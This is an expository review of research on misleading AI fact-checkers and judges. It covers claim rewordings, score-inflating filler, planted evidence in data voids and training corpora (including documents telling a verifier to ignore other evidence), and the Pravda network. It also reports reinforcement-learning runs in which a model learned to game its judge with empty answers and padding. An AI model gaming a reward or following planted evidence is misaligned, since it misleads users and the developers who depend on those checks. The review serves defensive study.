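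Vague wording, which replaces a precise detail with an approximate one, such as "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months", did the most damage to both the search for evidence and the reasoning about it. A keyword search, which looks for exact words, became 54 percentage points less likely to find the right page among its top five results, and a search based on meaning became 44 points less likely. Even when the researchers gave the verifier the correct evidence, it accepted 38% of the vaguely worded false claims on FEVER and 15% on a second benchmark with longer claims and more evidence. Repeating parts of a claim barely hurt the search and almost only affected the reasoning, with the verifier accepting about 17% of the false claims on average across the two benchmarks.

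With the correct evidence supplied, rewording claims with a randomly chosen technique lowered the main verifier's accuracy on FEVER from 94% to 76%, while a neutral paraphrase lowered it only to 91%. Most of the additional errors were false alarms. The verifier rejected 39% of the true claims it had previously accepted, but accepted only 7% of the false claims it had previously rejected.

An attacker who could try all 15 techniques on each claim and keep the most damaging one raised that 7% to 76%. The 76% is probably too high, because picking the worst of 15 versions also favors mislabeled ones, which became true when reworded but are still labeled false. If 1.5% of the versions had become true, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.985¹⁵, or about 20%, of the false claims would have at least one true version. Mistakes at that rate can't explain most of the 76%. But some retained techniques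 may also have left claims too vague to be clearly true or false, and it is debatable whether a verifier's verdict on such a claim should count as wrong.

### Sentences that raise the score without adding a fact

An attacker can also leave the false statement in a long answer unchanged and add harmless text around it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score how well a source supports a summary. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of scoring. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a score.

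To test how much of the task requires understanding, they first trained a small classifier to predict human judgments from surface features, such as word overlap between summary and source. All six metrics did well on summaries that the classifier judged correctly with confidence and much worse on those it got wrong. The metrics may therefore have relied on similar surface features, although the summaries the classifier got wrong could also just be harder.

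A second experiment used summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. The researchers compared the effect of these corrections with that of edits that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing. QuestEval's scores didn't meaningfully improve after the corrections. Scores from SummaC-Conv and the three trained models rose sharply when a random sentence from the source was added to the end of a summary that was still wrong, often as much as when the error was fixed. MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when a sentence was reworded to express the same fact using a negative. Only the prompted model's scores reliably rose after corrections and changed little after the other edits.

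Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that would raise scores by itself. From word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, they built an unfinished phrase about the document discussing something. They also wrote a sentence saying that the document supported the summary. Neither contains a fact from the source. When they replaced whole summaries with this text, the scores of SummaC-Conv and the three trained models rose by more than 0.2 on average. When they appended it to the summaries, the scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as they did after a real correction. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by small models and summaries by much stronger ones such as GPT-4.

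In one example, which the researchers say they picked for its effect, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 would still have caught that claim. In another, AlignScore's score for a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would have changed the verdict at the same threshold. The study reports average changes in score, not miss rates, so it shows that an attacker can move these metrics but not how many false summaries would get through.

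GPT-4o-mini's score hardly moved when the researchers added the empty text, but the model sometimes judged a summary by what it had learned in training instead of by the source. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia facts paired with invented alternatives, along with documents altered to support the inventions. A judge of faithfulness should prefer the true statement when the document is genuine and the invented one when the document has been altered. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported statement higher in only 0.2% of cases with genuine documents, but in about 3% with altered ones. The gap between the average scores of supported and unsupported statements was also smaller with altered documents.

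The judge still ranked about 97% of the pairs correctly when the documents were altered, so this failure is limited. It matters most when the source contains new information, such as a changed dosage or a revised law. A summary that repeats the outdated fact would match the judge's memory but contradict the source. An attacker could write such a summary without any tricky wording.

These metrics date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer checkers prompt a language model, or extract the claims from an answer and check each one against evidence. A sentence with no factual content gives a claim-by-claim checker nothing to verify. Padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements can still work if the checker reports only the share of claims that are supported. An answer with one true claim and one false claim scores 50%, and adding eight true claims raises the score to 90% even though the false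 claim is still there. Reporting each verdict separately avoids this problem.

### Fact-checkers that search the web

Systems that search the open web and reason with a language model should be harder to mislead by wording alone. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems, DEFAME, HiSS and LEMMA. Their attacker can submit claims and read the verdicts and explanations, but knows nothing about the system's internals and can't plant documents for it to find. The attacker develops each rewording on a substitute, a version of GPT-4o with web search, to avoid querying the target repeatedly.

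The attack uses three groups of strategies. The first makes the search harder, for example by using rare synonyms or describing a person without naming them. The second makes the reasoning harder with irrelevant true statements, complicated syntax, conditional phrasing or double negatives. The third turns a simple fact into a chain of facts, so a mistake about any one of them can make the verdict wrong. In each of up to ten rounds, language model agents propose a rewording, test it on the substitute, check its meaning and decide what to try next.

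During this process, each rewording had to make the substitute give a wrong verdict with an explanation that stayed on topic. The new claim also had to score at least 0.85 for similarity to the old one, and an entailment model had to find that each implied the other. In the final evaluation, Ou and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two claims didn't contradict each other. People reviewed the cases that passed only these looser criteria, to confirm that the factual content was the same and the claim was still readable.

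The test set contained 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true. The table gives each system's accuracy on the original claims, on claims altered by the most damaging of four character-level attacks from *FactEval*, and on the reworded claims.

| System | Original claims | Character-level attack | Reworded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search (the substitute) | 90.5% | not tested | 57.4% |
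| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

The attack transferred to all three targets, although it had been developed only on the substitute. The researchers report that it succeeded on 31.4% of claims against DEFAME, 19.5% against HiSS and 18.8% against LEMMA, compared with 36.6% against the substitute. An attacker could therefore prepare a misleading claim without querying the target system. The accuracy of DEFAME and LEMMA ended up close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on a balanced test set with two possible verdicts. But accuracy counts both rejected true claims and accepted false ones as errors, so these figures don't give the miss rate.

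Ou and colleagues note that the substitute often found a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. Rewording the claim can hide that article from a search. If the three target systems also benefited from such articles, some of their drop in accuracy came from no longer finding them. A new error in a chatbot's reply seldom has a published fact-check, so a verifier checking it would start from a lower accuracy and lose less in this way.

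Some of DEFAME's 25-point fall could reflect rewordings that changed a claim's meaning, and an experiment by Ou and colleagues shows that this risk is considerable. When they switched off the meaning check during the search for rewordings, the substitute changed its verdict on 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% of claims counted as successes after the final validity check, so nearly half of the changed verdicts came from invalid rewordings. With the meaning check on, the figures were 42.1% and 36.6%, so the final check discarded only about one in eight.

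The final stage may have let other invalid rewordings through. Its automatic criteria would accept a claim that drops its false detail, because "Reign Over Me is an American film" is similar to the version with the wrong year and doesn't contradict it. Cen and colleagues found that similarity filters pass most rewordings of that kind. Conditional rewordings are also doubtful, because saying something would be true under some condition is weaker than saying it is true. The human reviewers were meant to catch such cases, but Ou and colleagues don't report how many successes depended on the reviewers' judgment or how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

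Other work doesn't provide a single correction for rewordings that changed the claim. In Cen and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 against the Gemma verifier, the share of apparent successes that kept the original claim ranged from 5% when the model removed details to 100% when it added unsupported ones. The share was about 93% for linked statements, which most resemble the chains of facts in *DECEIVE-AFC*. The real fall for DEFAME would be about 20 points if a fifth of the successes against it were invalid, and about 12 if half were. Changed meaning is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because some of the rewordings passed the strict two-way test. The success rate under the strict criteria alone would give a firmer minimum, but Ou and colleagues don't report it for the three target systems.

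## How can false evidence mislead a verifier?

An attacker can mislead a verifier by changing the evidence instead of the claim's wording. A verifier that relies on retrieved documents inherits their faults, however well it compares them with the claim.

### One false claim, from search to verdict

In July 2026, Russia's defense ministry announced that its troops had taken the village of Volnoye in Ukraine. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, uses this announcement as a test case. According to the brief, the capture never happened, and only sites aligned with the Russian state reported it.

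Suppose a verifier has to check the sentence "Russia has taken control of Volnoye". It first searches for pages that mention the village. A planted document can mislead the verifier simply by existing, because almost no other pages mention the village.

The verifier then ranks the passages it found and keeps the top k, commonly those whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the claim's vector. This score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the claim, not whether the passage is true. Swamping works because copies of a passage can fill the top k without being any more convincing than the original. If k is 10 and a dozen sites repost the announcement, for example, the copies can take all ten places and push out an independent assessment of the front line.

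At the last step, the verifier compares the surviving passages with the claim, and a missing sentence can change the result. For example, a news report might repeat the announcement and then add that no independent monitor has confirmed it. Without that last sentence, the report appears to support the claim. If the missing sentence was the only evidence against the claim, even a careful verifier can conclude only that it lacks the information to decide.

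GDI asked two chatbots with web search about the village of Volnoye, since they go through much the same steps as a verifier. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim of a Russian capture to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large answered that Russia had taken the village, with no caveat. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. The ministry did announce that it had taken Volnoye, so reporting the announcement is accurate, and the falsehood appears when the model drops the attribution.

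Models also differ in how readily they follow planted text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six models against five families of poisoning attack. Open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answer to questions from one of the two test collections, while GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer. Declining avoids a miss, but it still helps an attacker who only wants to keep a verifier from confirming a true claim.

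### Earlier attacks on evidence

Researchers had tested each of these methods separately before 2026. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 13 attacks on evidence. One, from 2021, added search results that looked relevant but were neutral, which made useful pages harder to find with both keyword and vector searches. In 2022, Du and colleagues generated fake articles and found that verifiers' accuracy kept falling as they added more. That same year, Atanasova and colleagues deleted sentences and phrases from genuine evidence to test whether verifiers could detect that the remainder was insufficient. Verifiers detected missing dates most easily and had the most trouble with missing adverbial phrases.

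Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) rewrote evidence so that it supported claims it had refuted. They also paraphrased evidence to leave out the part relevant to the claim. One verifier still retrieved 54.4% of these edited passages, and its verdicts changed from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". Fact2Fiction (2025) was the first attack on fact-checking agents that split a claim into parts. It used the agents' own explanations to target those parts with false evidence.

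Liu and colleagues found published defenses against only two of the 13 attacks: the neutral results and the deletions. Across all types of attack on fact-checkers, they found defenses against 13 of 53.

### A verifier trained on contaminated evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured the effect of contaminating the evidence a verifier learns from. They used two collections of fact-checked claims with sentences from web reports. RAWFC labels claims as true, half true or false, and LIAR-RAW uses six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire".

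A language model wrote five fluent sentences for each training claim, all supporting a wrong label. For example, one planted sentence cited company statements to deny the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors during the COVID-19 pandemic. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

The false sentences filled up to 35.2% of the top results. Their share was this high because each claim had five sentences written specifically for it, and the ranking brought them together. An attacker targeting one claim would need only a handful of sentences, however large the corpus.

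In the worst case, contaminated training lowered the verifier's F1 on LIAR-RAW from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%. That is below the score of about 0.167 expected from random guessing among six equally common labels. The worst drop on RAWFC was 15.2%.

Those figures come from single training runs. When Qazi and colleagues repeated the training five times, the average drop on LIAR-RAW was 48% with one retriever and 50% with the other, so the large effect is real. On RAWFC the drop was about 7%, similar to the variation between runs. Qazi and colleagues point out that finer labels are easier to disturb, since the evidence only has to shift a verdict to the neighboring label. The share of planted text was also more than twice as high in LIAR-RAW.

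The researchers contaminated the evidence only during training and tested the verifier with clean evidence. The 46.9% therefore measures damage to what the verifier learned, not how often a well-trained verifier would accept a false document. The training data paired claims labeled "false" with sentences that confirmed them, so the model presumably learned that support from the evidence was a poor guide to the label. An attacker can cause this damage only by tampering with the corpus before the developer uses it. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a practical way to do this to several widely used collections for less than $60.

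In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test a finished verifier on claims whose evidence includes planted documents. They keep the claim and its label fixed and vary the proportion of planted documents, so harder claims can't explain a fall in accuracy. Some planted documents are genuine articles with a key name, number or date changed, and others instruct the verifier to ignore all other evidence. The experiments revealed weaknesses that tests on clean evidence had missed.

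### GLAD and what its attacker didn't know

Qazi and colleagues also developed a defense called GLAD, which filters evidence after retrieval. To be retrieved, a planted sentence has to resemble the claim, but it contradicts the genuine evidence, so it should differ slightly from the other results. GLAD scores 20 retrieved sentences for suspicion and keeps the 10 with the lowest scores.

The score is the average of two measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first is 1 minus the sentence's average cosine similarity to the other 19. For the second, GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by vocabulary and treats the largest cluster as genuine. It then computes 0.6d + 0.4(1 − n/20), where d is the sentence's distance from the center of the largest cluster and n is the size of the sentence's own cluster. The vocabulary measure did harm on its own because it mostly removed genuine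 evidence, but combining it with the first measure improved detection.

The table compares GLAD with two earlier filters. Recovery is the share of the lost F1 that a filter restored.

| Filter | Planted sentences removed, both collections | Recovery on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 70–86% | 73–80% |
| TrustRAG | 54–72% | 47–70% |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | 3–8% |

GLAD always discards half of the sentences, so a filter that chose at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones. Against that baseline, removing 70% is a modest success and removing 86% is a good one. On RAWFC, the damage was too small to measure recovery reliably, and GLAD and TrustRAG did about equally well with one of the two retrievers. Filtering clean evidence changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave GLAD on permanently without hurting performance much.

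The attacker in this study knew which kinds of retriever and classifier the verifier used but knew nothing about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues describe this as the easier setting and call a test against an informed attacker the most pressing next step. Their detection rates therefore don't show how well GLAD would protect against an attacker who is trying to get past it. RAGDefender's results suggest that detection rates may not hold when the attack changes. Its developers had reported 94% detection against text optimized by computer for retrieval, which often reads as gibberish, but the rate fell sharply when the planted text was fluent.

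GLAD also depends on genuine evidence outnumbering planted evidence. If planted sentences formed the largest cluster, the same rule would tend to keep them and discard the genuine ones. For example, a dozen reposts of the Volnoye announcement would be close to one another and share a vocabulary, which GLAD uses as signs of good evidence.

### Planted pages on the live web

Genuine evidence is least likely to outnumber false evidence in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. Hallucinated names tend to be data voids because nobody has written about things that don't exist.

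*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a planted page reaches a chatbot's answer. The researchers identified 56 data voids, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42.3% when it was on a site of medium or high visibility. Wording the questions skeptically helped only slightly, and results did not differ greatly between chatbots.

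In this study, an appearance could be just a link or a passage that the chatbot warned about. The chatbot used the page's content in 29.6% of responses, and only 26.8% of that content carried a warning, so about 22% of responses passed on planted content without a warning. This is the closest figure to a miss rate, although a chatbot can omit a warning without endorsing what it reports.

### The Pravda network

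The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 domains in a report, and the copy of that report in the AI Incident Database cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard argued that the network's real audience is AI. Publishing falsehoods in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve them is usually called "LLM grooming."

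NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that it had used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and that it had counted some answers as repeating a story when they had flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they ran 13 prompts four times on each of four chatbots from each of two countries, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), but only four of these used the links to support disinformation.

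Of the 34 links, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts that Alyukov and colleagues modeled on details found only in Pravda stories. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its sites should also have turned up in answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites when reliable coverage is missing, and that grooming has little to do with it.

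Alyukov and colleagues have stronger evidence for where the links appear than for why. Only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and repeating a prompt doesn't add a new topic. A data void is also compatible with a deliberate campaign, since somebody has to write the pages that fill the void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda sites copy almost everything. According to an analysis published by Riddle, their results don't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, because disinformation does best on obscure topics until somebody rebuts it.

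Later audits have produced rates both above and below NewsGuard's. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest, which used 6,000 automatically generated questions and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and some of the claims it tested were contested rather than plainly false.

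| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that backed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% (disputed) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | about 17% |
| GDI | Topics in data voids | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) stated the claim as true |

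Greene and Shapiro's result is reassuring, and it is the best evidence of what an ordinary user will see. But an attacker can choose the topic, so the result is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. The results on data voids are more relevant to that question.

AI assistants can cite sources linked to hostile states even where there is no data void. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, so this is evidence of bias in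 which sources the assistants retrieve, not of frequent misses.

Citations also can't show whether the network has changed what models learn in training, because they record only what a search returned. Measuring an effect on training would require switching off search and, ideally, comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. Some developers have acted without that evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, removed the network's domains from its training data.

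Blocking sites at the search stage may help less than expected. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the contested claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. One possible reason for the small difference is that other sites had repeated the same claims.

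### Integrity is not truth

Several defenses check whether anyone has tampered with a document or a stored conversation. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) study such checks for chatbots, which reread the stored conversation before each reply. Their system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, after every turn and recomputes it before the next one. If even one character has changed, the hashes won't match. For each model tested, this check caught all 126 alterations and raised no false alarms.

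Giovanny and colleagues also prove a limit, which they call "Integrity is not truth". The fingerprint depends only on the characters in the text, so a statement that was false from the start passes every time. The same applies to a digital signature, which shows who approved a text but not whether they were right.

Their system also checks provenance, the record of where each document came from. With all its checks on, the success rate of a well-known poisoning attack fell from 70% to 0%. But if an attacker takes over a source the system already trusts, the false documents arrive with a consistent record, so the provenance check accepts them.

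In the Volnoye example, a fingerprint of the news report taken before a sentence was deleted would expose the deletion. A provenance check could stop a planted page from an unknown site. Neither method would detect the falsehood in the ministry's own press release, which is authentic and unaltered, or in a dozen faithful copies of it. To find out whether the village changed hands, a verifier needs evidence that doesn't originate with the ministry.

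## What happens when answers are selected or trained to pass the verifier?

Selecting answers by a verifier's verdicts, or training a model on them, can get falsehoods past the verifier even when nobody intends it, whereas rewording a claim or planting a page to do so is deliberate.

### Picking an answer that passes

Suppose a model gets a question wrong every time, and the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability e. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it rejects all k of them is (1 − e)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one passes is

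1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With a miss rate of e = 2%, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 18% for ten wrong answers and 64% for 50. A miss rate that is low for single answers therefore offers little protection if the developer keeps sampling until an answer passes.

Real attempts aren't independent, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. If all 50 attempts give the same wrong answer and the verifier always treats it the same way, the chance that at least one passes stays at 2%. Most cases fall somewhere in between. For example, wrong answers to one question in ten might each pass with probability 20%, while wrong answers to the other questions never pass. The average pass rate is still 2%, but with 50 wrong answers per question, at least one will almost certainly pass on a tenth of the questions and none will pass on the rest. The developer therefore can't work out the damage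 from e and k alone, and has to check a sample of the selected answers.

The formula covers questions that the model never answers correctly. If a share a of its attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of those, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

With e still at 2%, this share is about 2% when half of the attempts are correct, but 66% when only one in a hundred is. The verifier is the same in both cases, but on a hard question it receives far more wrong answers for every right one.

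In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on math problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted one, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the same kind of sample showed the same trend but flagged far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group. Rao and colleagues describe many such errors as lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer.

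Training on solutions selected from more attempts can fail to improve the model. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the best of 16 attempts per problem, they had three times as many training examples as with two attempts. But the model averaged 20.7% on five math benchmarks, compared with 21.7% for the one trained on the best of two. The gap is small, and false acceptances may not explain all of it, since rare solutions also require larger changes to the model.

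### A judge that rewarded empty answers

Selection doesn't change the model, but training changes which answers it produces, so e itself can rise. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which e rose to about 90%. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no, and a yes earned the reward.

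During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. In 94% of its responses, it wrote only a short heading introducing a thought process. Nearly all the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, although none of them answered the question.

To find out whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues chose ten responses without content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were openings that announce a solution without giving one, including versions in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the whole answer to every question in test sets from five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain math problems, from grade school to competition level, and two cover a wide range of subjects. The judges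 again had the reference answer.

The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, averaged over all responses and benchmarks, and the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one benchmark. The last column shows the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of ordinary grading.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
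| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on normal answers did not reliably show this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B graded 94.3% of normal answers correctly but accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. A test set of normal answers contains almost no blank spaces or bare headings, so it can't show how a judge treats them. When a judge is used as a reward, the worst case matters more than the average, because training will tend to find the response that earns the highest reward. General-Verifier accepted fewer than one in ten empty answers on average, but it accepted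 one of the openings on 87% of the competition problems.

Larger judges were often worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the answer it is supposed to grade. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school math and from 79% to 3% on MATH, which fits the explanation. However, it fell only from 62% to 50% on one of the two general benchmarks. Judges of general questions also often need to see the question.

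Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that voting alone can make things worse, because it removes occasional errors but makes errors that occur more than half the time almost certain. In its constructed example, a verifier has a 75% chance of accepting each of six wrong answers in ten, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other four. A single check accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many checks accepts about 60%, because it almost always accepts the first group and rejects the second.

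### What the repair fixed

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding examples of it to a judge's training data. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labeled it wrong. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples. The smaller one, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average.

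Only part of that figure is due to the truncated answers. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples without the truncated ones, already accepted only 1.1%. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, so ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of the improvement. The truncated answers made more difference in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They also did little harm to normal grading, since Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did.

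None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so the judge had learned to reject more than the exact strings it was trained on. But the ten were fixed in advance and closely resembled what the repair had targeted. Zhao and colleagues also searched for new responses similar to the original ones, and some misled GPT-4o on up to half of the grade-school problems. They do not report testing the repaired judges on these new responses or using a repaired judge as the reward in reinforcement learning.

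*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested Master-RM with a much larger and more varied collection of short responses. The judge accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with almost none for the original ten. Trying more strings raises this kind of rate, just as more attempts raise the chance of passing in the selection formula. Master-RM accepted none of the strings when they were attached to a real but incorrect solution instead of replacing it. The remaining weakness seems to concern answers without content rather than ordinary wrong answers.

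Li and colleagues also ran the missing reinforcement learning experiment, but they used a different judge, Qwen3-30B, and their own repair of it. They trained a very small model on 500 math problems, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the repaired one. Each run produced 8,000 answers.

| | Original judge | Repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run (mean) | 655 | 42 |
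| Runs with 200 or more wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |

Across these runs and a similar set on grade-school problems, 88% of the original judge's false acceptances were empty answers. The repair nearly eliminated these false acceptances, although it had targeted other responses. This is better evidence than results from a fixed list of test inputs, because training could lead the model to any answer the judge would wrongly accept.

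This evidence still comes from one kind of task and mostly one small model. When General-Verifier supplied the reward, all five runs collapsed in a different way. The verifier made up the missing final answer to an unfinished solution and then approved it. A fix aimed at empty answers might not prevent that failure.

### Rewarding factual answers

The judges in these experiments had a reference answer, which most hallucination verifiers lack. A verifier that checks the claims in a long answer can still be easy to pass, because an answer that makes few claims is less likely to contain an error.

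Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on VeriScore, a verifier that extracts claims from an answer and checks each one against Google search results. Let T be the number of claims in an answer and F the number that the search results support. The full reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·R.

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail. In the third, R is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise, so this term rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

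In early experiments, the researchers saw training produce the same kind of padding that an attacker might use, which could raise the first two terms without answering the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different rewards to measure the effect of each term, then tested the models on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the original model's.

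| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
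| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision alone made 12% fewer claims in total, but it made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. The 1 in the reward's denominator may have discouraged answers with few claims, because a single correct claim earns only 0.5 while 50 correct claims earn 0.98. Adding a reward for detail produced the best precision in the table but the least preferred answers, and Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but irrelevant.

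Rewarding relevance fixed most of this. Precision was less than two points lower than with a reward for precision alone, and GPT-4o now picked the trained model's answers slightly more often than the original's. A high weight on detail brought the problem back even with the relevance term. The reward adds the terms together, so a long list of easy facts can make up for a poor answer to the question.

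Earlier in the same project, before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues generated ten answers to each training question, kept the most precise one and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision probably caused some of this loss of detail, though the prompt used to write the ten answers may also have contributed.

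Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to reward the models and to measure their precision, so these figures can't show whether training also favored false claims that VeriScore tends to accept. They ran VeriScore with different language models in training and testing, which rules out the narrower explanation that the trained model only learned one language model's quirks. They didn't have people check the claims, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. The fall in unsupported claims from 22 to 11 is probably too large to be entirely an artifact, but it is unknown how much of it reflects a real gain in accuracy.

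Other projects combine factuality with different reward terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds a score for readability and general quality, a format requirement, and a penalty for excessive length that would discourage padding. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of a model's reasoning steps to a reward for a correct final answer. A model could still raise that average with irrelevant true steps, but it can't earn the final-answer reward that way.

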